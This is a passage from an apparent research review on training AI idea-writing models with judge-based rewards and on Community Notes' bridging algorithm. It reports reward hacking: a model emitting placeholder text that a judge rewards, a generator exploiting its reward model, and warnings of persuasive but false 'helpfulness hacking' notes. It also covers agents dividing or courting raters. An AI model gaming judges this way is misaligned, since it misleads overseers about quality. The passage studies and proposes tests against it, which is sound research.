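Several teams have trained language models to write research ideas, much as El and Zou trained theirs to win votes. The judge is usually another model that scores or compares the ideas. No team rewarded its model for dividing the judges, so this work provides no direct evidence of controversy-seeking. But it is the closest evidence on how an idea-writing model responds to a flawed judge and how well it can learn one rater's taste.

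### Reviews and citations as rewards

Training needs far more judgements than a panel of experts could supply, so developers have turned to judgements researchers have already made, such as conference reviews. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 24,445 ICLR submissions to predict a paper's average review score from its abstract. They then tested whether it could predict which of 100 later submissions averaged above 5.5, roughly the line between rejection and acceptance. The model was right 72% of the time, compared with 65% for three researchers with reviewing experience and 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

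AlphaResearch is an agent that searches for better algorithms and uses the reward model to filter its ideas. It drops ideas with a predicted score of 5.5 or less, then turns the rest into programs and runs them. Yu and colleagues don't train the agent on the scores, so it has less opportunity to learn the filter's weaknesses than an agent updated on them after every batch.

It is unclear how much the filter helped. On a problem about packing circles into a square, it rejected 151 ideas, of which 43 were workable. Yu and colleagues count the other 108 as correct rejections and report an accuracy of 71.5%. But they also report that only 28.9% of the ideas the agent tried on this problem ran successfully, almost the same as the 28.5% of rejected ideas that were workable. If the two figures are comparable, rejecting ideas at random would have done about as well.

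AlphaResearch's reward model predicts only the average reviewer score, so a developer couldn't use it to reward disagreement. But the conference's records include each reviewer's score, so it would not be hard to train a second model to predict the spread and add that prediction to an idea-writing model's reward as a bonus.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained a judge to pick the paper with more citations. A small version of the judge got 77.3% of the test pairs right, up from 58.1% before training. They then trained a second model to propose follow-ups to published papers. It writes several ideas at a time, the judge compares every pair, and the reward for idea i is

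rᵢ = wᵢ / (G − 1),

where wᵢ is the number of comparisons the idea wins and G is the number of ideas in the group.

A citation counts the same whether the citing author builds on a paper or attacks it, just as an angry reaction on Facebook used to raise a post's score. A provocative paper might therefore do well by this measure, although the results don't show that the trained model became more provocative. The small judge also picked the paper with more online attention in 82.6% of pairs, so it had learned something about what gets noticed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that papers that become influential late are at a disadvantage. Papers with contested ideas may well be among them.

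The larger of the two idea-writing models beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. When the team replaced the citation-trained judge with the version from before that training, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on citations. Three other language models judged the ideas and nobody carried them out, so part of the improvement may be in writing ideas that language models rate highly.

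### Rewarding a match with a published paper

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, avoided asking a judge how good an idea is. They reasoned that language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty, so their judge decides only whether an idea matches one that a leading conference has already accepted. Training works as follows:

1. A language model reads a paper from ICLR 2024 or NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, and extracts the research question without revealing the paper's answer.
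2. The model in training, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, proposes eight ideas for answering the question.
3. The judge compares each idea with the paper's abstract and gives it a 1 if the core method matches and a 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes ideas that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If one idea in a group of eight earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the successful idea is 0.875 above average and the others are only 0.125 below it. Successes are rare early in training, so any trait the few successful outputs share can spread quickly, even if it has nothing to do with good research.

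### Rewards for an empty page

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge and saw many kinds of reward hacking. Some ideas were far too long, some were very specific but irrelevant to the question, and others were so vague that they hardly proposed anything. The vague ideas probably scored well because they contained little that a judge could find in conflict with the abstract.

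The most extreme outputs contained no idea. The model wrote "... your detailed explanation here ..." in place of its reasoning and "... your answer here ..." in place of the idea. The judge's prompt included the research question and the published abstract. The judge generated its own idea, found that it strongly matched the abstract, and gave the output a score of 1.

The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. On a chart, this would have looked like success. The team discovered the trick by reading outputs that had earned a 1, and then changed the judge. In its later instructions, the team tells the judging models not to invent an idea when the text is only a placeholder.

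The model could have learned to do this without any intention, though Salimi and colleagues write that it did so "intentionally". Its prompt showed the required format with bracketed blanks, so the model may have copied something like them by accident, earned a reward and become more likely to do it again.

An ambiguous proposal works similarly, because readers fill in the missing meaning themselves. This judge filled in the right meaning only because it had the published abstract. Experts assessing a new proposal have no such abstract, and they would not give an empty page a high score, but they might still fill in a half-specified plan with the version they would have chosen.

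### A stricter judge

To choose a better judge, the team collected 177 ideas from several training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. Seven experts decided by majority vote whether each idea matched its paper. The team ran each candidate judge on the whole set five times. In the table, precision is the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, and recall is the share of deserving ideas that received it.

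| Type of judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one decision | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Numerical similarity of the texts | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Checklist of the paper's methods | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of technical keywords | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Simulated conference review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Final judge: two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

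The final judge consists of three copies of one language model with different instructions. Two analysts compare the idea with the abstract and respond to each other, and an evaluator reads their discussion and decides. In one example, an analyst first leaned towards a 0 because the idea left out a theoretical guarantee and an application. The other analyst argued that these were secondary, and the first changed its verdict. The disagreement led to a closer look at the idea and a single decision, whereas a variance bonus would have raised the reward because the analysts disagreed.

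The table implies that about 56 of the 177 ideas matched their papers. The one-decision judge rewarded about 27 of these, plus about five that didn't match. The final judge rewarded about 17 of the matching ideas and none of the others. It was less accurate overall, but Salimi and colleagues prefer a missed reward to a false one, because a false reward can teach the model a shortcut. This preference makes sense when a model can repeat a successful shortcut thousands of times.

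The perfect precision is uncertain because it rests on only about 17 rewarded ideas. The true share of undeserved rewards could still be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. The team also chose this judge after trying many others on the same 177 ideas, which favours a judge that scored well by luck. A version with three analysts had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.37, and the difference in precision is about one idea per run.

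Training also tests a judge much harder than a fixed set of examples does. With the full training data, eight ideas per question and 15 passes, the judge would score about 297,000 ideas. Even a mistake it makes once in 10,000 ideas would occur about thirty times, and each occurrence would make the model more likely to repeat whatever caused it.

### What the low recall means for unusual ideas

A recall of 0.30 means that seven in ten ideas the experts considered a match earned no reward. Presumably, ideas that described the published method in unfamiliar terms were especially likely to be missed, because the analysts had to recognise the method.

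The recall figure understates the loss for original ideas. Suppose a research question has two good answers, the published one and another that nobody has tried. A model that proposes the untried answer gets a 0 every time, and that 0 counts as correct under the experts' labels because the idea doesn't match the paper. Recall falls only when the judge misses an idea that does match, so a judge with a recall of 1.00 would still give the untried answer a 0. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

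The choice of papers makes the problem worse for contested ideas, because the team kept roughly half of the accepted papers, those with the highest review scores. A paper that had deeply divided its reviewers was less likely to be among the answers the model could earn a reward for matching.

On a scale from 1 to 5, human experts nevertheless rated the trained model's ideas higher on average than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93), though lower for feasibility (3.13 vs. 3.29). The ideas addressed 30 open questions from PhD students. Some of the gain may be due to selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel. The averages also don't show whether the experts disagreed more about the trained model's ideas.

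### A reward model for each researcher

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, accept that researchers want different things and try to give each of them ideas to their own taste. They collected 2,000 ideas for 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated all of them. For each of the five raters, the team trained a separate reward model, froze it, and used it to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to write ideas:

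1. The idea writer reads a request and a literature review, and produces eight ideas.
2. Another model restates each idea in plain, restrained words, a step called neutral rewriting.
3. The rater's reward model scores the rewritten idea for taste.
4. A quality judge scores the original idea from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence.
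5. Training favours the ideas with the highest combined rewards among the eight.

The combined reward is

R = T − Q − F − L.

T is the taste score. Q is the sum of the five quality penalties, each (4 − s)/4 for a quality score of s. F is 2 if the format is invalid and 0 otherwise. L is a length penalty that rises from 0 at 2,000 characters to 2 at 4,000.

Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.6 and quality scores of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The quality penalties add up to 1.25, so a short, correctly formatted version earns 3.35. A 3,000-character version would earn 2.35.

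The language models' ratings ranged from 0 to 7 after scaling, while the two people's ranged from −2 to 2. The quality penalties can remove up to five points in either case, so they may have influenced the ideas written for the people more strongly.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the reward models had learned individual tastes by giving them pairs of ideas for the same request and counting how often the models ranked each pair as a given rater had. Random guessing would match the rater about 50% of the time.

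| Rater whose choices the model predicts | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

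The matched reward model predicted each rater's choices best, but often by a small margin. Haiku's model predicted Terra's choices almost as well as Terra's own model did, and PhD 2's model was less than two points behind PhD 1's own model on PhD 1's choices. The matched models also had a small advantage, because the team selected the best version of each by its accuracy on the same 80 requests.

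The widest gap in the table is between people and language models. The model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 2's choices slightly worse than chance. The gap may be partly due to a difference in input, since only the models trained on language-model ratings also received the literature review.

### Writing for one rater

Each rater then chose between unlabeled pairs of ideas, one from the TIGER model trained for that rater and one from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025. Out of 76 pairs, Terra chose TIGER's idea in 46, Gemini in 52 and Haiku in 43. PhD 1 chose it in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30.

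Only Gemini's result is clearly not due to chance. Between them, the two people chose TIGER's idea in 36 of 60 pairs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Even a clear win over GPT-4.1 could mean only that TIGER's ideas were better in general, not that they suited a particular rater better.

A second test addresses that objection by having each of the three language models choose between an idea from its own TIGER model and one from a TIGER model trained for another rater. The idea from the rater's own model won 128 of the 180 comparisons, and these ideas came out ahead in all six match-ups. This is good evidence that training can steer ideas towards one language model's preferences. The test did not include the two PhD researchers, so it doesn't show whether TIGER can tailor ideas to one person rather than another.

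### Training without the safeguards

Gu and colleagues also trained three reduced versions of the Terra model and had Terra compare the reduced versions' ideas with the full version's on 76 requests.

| What the team removed | Wins for the reduced version | Wins for the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for Terra's taste | 25 | 51 |
| Quality penalties | 7 | 69 |
| Neutral rewriting | 31 | 45 |

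The version without quality penalties still had a reward model trained on Terra's own ratings. The generator learned to score highly on that reward model, but Terra then rejected nine in ten of its ideas. A reward model that gets about 77% of pairs right makes many mistakes that training can exploit. Gu and colleagues had expected a model to earn undeserved scores with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims of success in experiments that were never run.

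TIGER's quality judge can catch some repackaging because it reads the literature review alongside the idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) argues that a judge that sees only the final text can't tell whether anyone checked its claims against earlier work. Such a judge may then score an idea higher when its sources are hidden than when they are cited. In a small test in the paper, one judge preferred the researchers' own next version of an idea in 13 pairs and a quick rewrite, made without tools, in 9. The difference is too small to show that the judge could tell them apart.

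The result for neutral rewriting is much weaker than the one for quality penalties. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about 14% of the time. All versions of the model also had instructions to write in plain, restrained language, so the rewriting had less to change.

Gu and colleagues' evaluation procedure may also limit this comparison, because it shows the judge neutral rewrites of both ideas. If they followed it here, Terra never saw any overheated wording that the model might have learned when it was rewarded on the original text. The comparison would then show only whether the ideas themselves had become worse. It is therefore weak evidence either way about whether rewriting prevents provocation.

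Neutral rewriting should affect provocative proposals more than polarizing ones. The rewriter is told to remove hype and unsupported certainty but leave the scientific content alone. It would delete an opening such as "Safety evaluations are theatre", but it would keep a plan to stop all behavioural testing for two years. If a sentence is ambiguous, the rewriter could keep the ambiguity, or it could choose one reading and possibly change what the agent had proposed. Gu and colleagues say that someone still needs to examine how well rewriting preserves content.

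### From one judge to a panel

An agent trained on the champion rule needs only one enthusiastic rater, so TIGER's success in writing for a particular language model is relevant to it. The evidence for human raters is only suggestive. If a designer trained a reward model for each of five raters and used the highest predicted score as the reward, the agent could write for whichever rater was easiest to please. It could also write for whichever reward model was easiest to exploit, a problem that led to bad results in the version without quality penalties even with only one reward model.

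The variance bonus needs raters who differ in ways the agent can predict. TIGER's two PhD researchers showed little disagreement of this kind, since each one's reward model predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time. The agent could probably split a panel of people and language models more easily, by writing ideas that the models rate highly and the people don't.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) also found much higher agreement among language models than among people. Three models chose the better hypothesis in each of 100 pairs, and their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a preliminary study, people judging 100 pairs from computer science reached only 0.44. On a panel made up only of such models, an idea would rarely receive much of a variance bonus, whether it was a provocation or a sound but contested proposal.

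But language models don't always agree that closely. In a pilot study for TIGER, their rankings of ideas for the same request had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. How much they agree may depend on how similar the ideas are in quality and on what the developers ask them to judge.

Some developers discard outputs on which judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) divides the gap between the highest and lowest ratings by the largest gap the scale allows. Ratings of 9 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 give 7/9, or about 0.78. If the result is above a chosen threshold, training replaces that output's reward with the average reward of the outputs in its group that stayed below the threshold. This makes the output neither more nor less likely. An agent trained this way has no incentive to split its judges, but it also can't learn from a disputed proposal that deserved its 9.

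## Community Notes: a reward for agreement across camps

A rule can also reward approval from raters who usually disagree with one another. X has used such a bridging rule for years in Community Notes, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. X displays a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and since 2025 AI systems have been writing notes too. The programme gives some evidence of how writers behave when their notes need agreement across camps to be displayed.

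### How the rating model works

A contributor rates a note as Helpful (1), Somewhat helpful (0.5) or Not helpful (0). A high average may only mean that most of the raters already agreed with the note. To separate that from general appeal, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a constant that applies to every rating, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the general helpfulness of note n. The symbols fᵤ and fₙ give the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm estimates each rater's position from past ratings, and the resulting scale closely follows the political left-right divide, according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

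Only iₙ counts toward whether a note is displayed. The algorithm chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of μ and of every iᵤ and iₙ, and 0.03 times the square of every fᵤ and fₙ. Because the penalty on general helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the model attributes praise to a shared viewpoint wherever the ratings allow.

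In the 2022 version, a note was rated Helpful if its iₙ was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or less. Notes in between stayed undecided. Scoring now takes more than one phase, but the core model was still in use in May 2026, when De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) ran X's published code for *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

### A partisan note against a mild one

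Suppose every rater in camp A has a viewpoint of +1 and every rater in camp B has a viewpoint of −1. All raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2. A partisan note gets eight Helpful ratings from camp A and two Not helpful ratings from camp B. A mild note gets two Helpful and three Somewhat helpful ratings from each camp.

Both camps give the mild note an average of 0.7, so viewpoint explains nothing and fₙ is zero. The best iₙ is then the one that minimises

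10(0.5 − iₙ)² + 0.15iₙ²,

which is 5/10.15, or 0.49. For the partisan note, setting the derivatives with respect to iₙ and fₙ to zero gives

10.15iₙ + 6fₙ = 6 and 6iₙ + 10.03fₙ = 6.8,

so iₙ is 0.29 and fₙ is 0.50.

| Note | Camp A | Camp B | Average rating | General helpfulness | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan, before camp B rates it | 8 Helpful | No ratings | 1.00 | 0.13 | No |
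| Partisan, after camp B rates it | 8 Helpful | 2 Not helpful | 0.80 | 0.29 | No |
| Mild | 2 Helpful, 3 Somewhat helpful | 2 Helpful, 3 Somewhat helpful | 0.70 | 0.49 | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher average rating but scores lower. Camp B's hostile ratings raise its score from 0.13 to 0.29. With ratings from camp A alone, the model predicts that camp B would rate the note at −0.33, which is below the bottom of the scale, so two actual zeros are better than predicted. But in this example, hostile ratings cannot raise the score above about 0.30, however many there are. Facebook's old formula did not limit how much a post could gain from outrage.

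### What the rule achieves

Birdwatch's original, simpler rule required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be Helpful. Wojcik's team compared it with the bridging rule in a survey of Twitter users. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw a note chosen by the bridging rule were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and those who saw one chosen by the original rule were 22% less likely. Both Republicans and Democrats found the bridging rule's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about 10 and 3 percentage points respectively.

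The 41% figure is probably too high, because the team used that survey to choose its algorithm. In a later survey the effect was 26%, though that survey also included notes that scored too low to be shown publicly.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, cite three later studies of notes on the platform. In one, 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, and a third put the average reduction in the spread of misleading posts at 62%. The accuracy figure covers only one topic, for which official sources are plentiful.

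However, a note can't slow a post's spread until the note appears. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a May 2026 study of 237,180 posts with notes, which found that notes often arrive too late for the early stage when posts spread fastest.

### What it misses

Most notes never appear. Renée DiResta, in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), says that about 87% never get enough ratings to reach a verdict. But a shortage of ratings is only part of the reason. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, and Miller and colleagues report that 46% of undecided notes had at least that many. Many of these must have failed because their raters didn't agree.

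Community Notes works worst on contested subjects. DiResta describes a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Users proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, and about 2% had become Helpful when she checked. She also reports on a July 2026 study of 1.9 million notes from 13 countries, which found that the system was poor at surfacing corrections on polarizing subjects and attributed this to the algorithm's design.

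A hostile camp can also organise to block a note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a case in which a correction reached Helpful status about three hours after a false post. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram followers to vote the note down, and within about a day it had lost that status. The investigators found at least twenty other appeals of this kind from two channels. Such a campaign would achieve nothing under the champion rule. But protecting a minority's favourite from hostile raters conflicts with protecting everyone else from that favourite, and Community Notes chooses the second aim even though it lets hostile raters block notes.

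### AI systems that write notes

In 2025 X opened an interface that lets developers submit AI-written notes. People still do all the rating, and they can see which notes an AI wrote. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started, but that comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

Much of the output comes from the team's own system, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. It works in four steps:

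1. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note. In the largest feed it passes only 17% of posts.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
4. Once people start rating a note, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

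Each step selects for raters' approval, although one check in step 3 also compares a note's sources with the pictures in the post. Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and the use of raters' time, but not the accuracy of the AI's notes.

The system also rewards AI writers for choosing agreeable subjects. How many notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate,

h = (H − N) / (H + N + U),

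where H, N and U are its recent numbers of Helpful, Not Helpful and undecided notes. (Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count.) A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a hit rate of 20% allows 500. Doubling the hit rate therefore raises the daily surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful notes from about 5 to about 100.

DiResta built her bot to correct election rumours, but it has begun to write about health to improve its ratings. Its notes may all be accurate, but those on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, do well, while one saying that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer gets a very negative reception. Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts a similar shift in topic among grant applicants.

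### Whether both camps like the AI's notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters more often credited the AI's notes with neutral language and good sources.

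The AI's notes nevertheless became Helpful less often, at 13.07% compared with 18.02% for people. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, because their writer couldn't see a post until enough users had flagged it. Its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the formula's penalty lowers the score of notes with few ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. The difference in how many notes reached Helpful status was then too small to distinguish from chance.

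Since February 2026, X has also let raters suggest changes to AI drafts. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that suggestions challenging a draft's main claim improved its score the most. This is encouraging for anyone who wants raters' reasons to count as well as their scores, but it is based on only 285 revisions. These notes still became Helpful less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

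### Training a model on agreement

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by Li, De and colleagues (2025), proposes to train note writers on this kind of feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft, and the reward would be the expected iₙ calculated from those predictions. Because the system would simulate ratings from every camp, a draft couldn't score well just because only sympathetic users had rated it.

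Several of the paper's authors work on Community Notes, and they warn that a model might become very good at writing notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". A more capable model could also assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. Requiring agreement across camps gives some protection, since people who distrust a claim have a reason to check it, but it doesn't protect against an error that both camps find plausible.

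The second worry is uniformity. Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only on the predicted score would quickly settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach, but a model could learn to exploit the measure of novelty too.

The version of Grok with extra training on raters' preferences is the closest system in use to this proposal, but Miller and colleagues don't report what reward its training used or whether its notes have become more alike. The similarity of its notes would be worth checking, because a single system now writes about two in five proposed notes.

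### The rule on a panel of experts

A bridging rule for research proposals would not reward disagreement itself, but it would often rank proposals the same way as the plain mean. If equal numbers of raters from two equally opposed camps score every proposal, the viewpoint terms cancel out and iₙ gives exactly the same ranking as the average score. A proposal scored 9, 9, 2 and 2 then ranks below one scored 6 by all four raters, which the variance bonus and the champion rule were meant to prevent.

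The ranking can differ from a ranking by mean score when one camp has more raters. In the worked example with five raters, suppose the two who liked the contested proposal form one camp and the other three form another. Without its small penalties, the rule scores each proposal halfway between the two camps' averages. The contested proposal then gets 6.6 instead of its mean of 6.0, and the provocation gets 5.5 instead of 4.6. The solid proposal still ranks first, with an unchanged score of 7.

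Under this rule, an agent could still increase its reward by being provocative if, for example, it gained three points in one camp and lost only two in the other, but the disagreement itself would not add to the reward.

Unlike a variance bonus, the rule would favour a fair test between Linton's two schools of cancer research over a partisan proposal from either. But it would not reward proposals that one camp considers mistaken from the start, including those that later turn out to be right.

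Estimating viewpoints also takes far more data than a panel usually produces. After discarding the records with the fewest ratings, Wojcik and colleagues had 3,261 raters who had rated an average of 38 notes each, and the notes they rated in common showed who tended to agree with whom. The Villum Experiment has 21 reviewers and three scores per proposal. The Community Notes model has two unknowns for each proposal, two for each reviewer and one constant, so the scores wouldn't outnumber the unknowns until the panel had read 44 proposals. A proposal's three reviewers might also all come from the same camp.

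Two other features of the 2022 algorithm would work badly for experts. It placed everyone on a single scale, which works when most disputes follow party lines, but a researcher may side with one group about interpretability and with another about evaluations. It also excluded raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. Such filtering keeps careless and malicious users out on X, but on a panel of five it could remove the only specialist who noticed something the others missed.

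Reward models could supply the missing scores, as Li and colleagues propose for notes. But the models would first have to learn how the camps differ, and TIGER's reward models barely distinguished between its two PhD researchers.

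## How controversy-seeking would show up

Under a variance bonus or the champion rule, the scores that set the reward can't show whether an agent is finding contested but sound proposals or just dividing its raters. Scores of 9, 9, 2 and 2 could mean either. To distinguish the two during training, the tests in the table below use extra information, such as second readings, rewritten proposals and facts about the raters. Nobody appears to have run these tests on an agent that writes research proposals, so the predicted results are inferences from how the rewards work.

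All of the tests need a baseline, because grant reviewers disagree widely even about proposals that people wrote in good faith. A wide spread of ratings therefore means little on its own. The designer can mix the trained agent's proposals with human ones and with some that the agent wrote before training, without telling the raters which is which, and compare the results.

| Route | Test | Sign of controversy-seeking | Innocent explanation |
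|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizing | Track the mean, the spread and later research results separately | Only the spread rises | The agent has moved to more original questions |
| Polarizing | Look at the shape of the scores | They gather at both ends of the scale | The field is split on an important question |
| Polarizing | Predict each score from the rater's known research camp | The predictions improve during training | The proposals address what the camps disagree about |
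| Provocative | Score a neutral rewrite | The spread shrinks | The rewrite lost or clarified something important |
| Ambiguous | Ask raters to restate the claim | High and low scorers state different claims | The idea is complicated |
| Ambiguous | Have the same raters score again | Many scores change | Raters were careless or have learned something |
| Ambiguous | Answer a clarifying question, then rescore | The disagreement disappears | The proposal left out a detail by accident |
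| Champion targeting | Record who gives the highest score | The same rater does, again and again | That rater is the only specialist |
| Champion targeting | Compare proposals with raters' own papers | The wording echoes the champion's | Specialists share technical terms |

### A wider spread without better research

Under the variance bonus, a designer can work out how much of a rise in reward comes from the spread in scores. Suppose λ is 0.5, and during training the mean score falls from 5.8 to 5.7 while the standard deviation doubles from 1.5 to 3. The reward rises from 6.55 to 7.20, which would look like progress on a chart even though the raters like the proposals slightly less on average. The agent may still have found better research that only some raters recognise, but someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals to show that.

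Originality can also increase rater disagreement. Annotators of an argument-quality dataset used in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) agreed completely on about two-thirds of the arguments when they judged validity, but on only half when they judged novelty.

If raters choose between pairs of proposals instead of scoring each one, they may also disagree more simply because the proposals have become similar. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people disagree when two options are close in quality. They cite earlier work in which researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model.

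The designer can run the test for research camps without knowing the camps in advance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes having raters judge one another's labels. Its model estimates how much acceptance depends on the item, the labeller, the judge, and the particular pairing of labeller and judge. If some pairs keep accepting each other's reasoning more than their individual habits would explain, the two people in each pair probably belong to the same camp.

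A good proposal about a disputed question would also divide raters by camp, so the designer should check whether the agent keeps returning to the same one or two disputes.

### Provocative wording and empty equations

To test for provocation, a designer could give the original proposal to half the raters and a neutral rewrite to the other half, with each camp equally represented in both groups. Each rater would see only one version, because someone who read both would remember the first. The comparison in TIGER gave only weak evidence about neutral rewriting, so it is unknown how much the rewrite should reduce the spread of ratings.

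Rewriting would also leave in empty material that looks technical. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested how readers respond to such material, using 200 American adults recruited online who reported having a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the research quality from 0 to 100.

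For each participant, Eriksson picked one of two abstracts at random and added a sentence to the end of it. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which had nothing to do with either abstract, and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The table shows how much higher participants rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

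| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Chance would rarely produce differences this large between fields (p = 0.006), although individual responses within each field varied far more than the field averages did. Reading more research didn't seem to protect people, since the effect was at least as strong among those who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

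A meaningless sentence therefore affected readers differently depending on their training. But an agent would gain little from this difference through the variance bonus. On a panel split evenly between science and humanities graduates, the equation would raise the mean by about 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the standard deviation was already 1.5, and the equation had no special effect on raters who already liked the proposal, the standard deviation would grow by only about 0.04. At λ = 0.5, the agent would gain more than ten times as much from the mean as from the bonus, so a reward based on the mean alone would also encourage the equation.

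Most alignment researchers have technical training, so an irrelevant equation may not impress them, but jargon from a field they don't know still might. Eriksson cites an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

### Different readings of one proposal

To test for ambiguity, raters could write down the main claim in one sentence before scoring, and someone who hasn't seen the scores could sort the sentences by meaning. Suppose a proposal would use the consistency of a model's answers to "establish its alignment". If ambiguity is dividing the panel, raters who think this means that inconsistent answers are a warning sign should give high scores, and raters who think it means that consistent answers prove a model safe should give low ones. If each reading gets both high and low scores,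 something else is dividing the panel.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate uncertainty from disagreement by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores. A wide range means the rater is unsure, and ranges that barely overlap mean the raters disagree. They tried this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of items narrowed the ranges by 21.4% and 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines that other raters had written after discussing such cases reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. Part of these improvements may be regression to the mean, since extreme items tend to look less extreme when measured again.

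Across all items, the added context slightly increased disagreement, by 2.1% and 3.5%. A clarifying answer about a research proposal might also increase disagreement slightly, and raters who remain divided after reading it probably disagree about the substance.

Ranges would miss some ambiguous proposals, however. A rater who sees only the sensible meaning might answer "8 to 9", and one who sees only the false meaning might answer "2 to 3". Because these ranges are narrow and don't overlap, the method would classify the ambiguity as disagreement. Asking raters to restate the proposal would catch it.

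Disagreement can disappear after clarification even if the proposal wasn't vague. Gooding and Mansoor report that in the work on summaries, agreement among researchers rose to about 95% once they discussed the comparisons. Some may have noticed a mistake they had missed, or deferred to a colleague. Raters should therefore read the answer to a clarifying question separately.

### Scoring the same proposals twice

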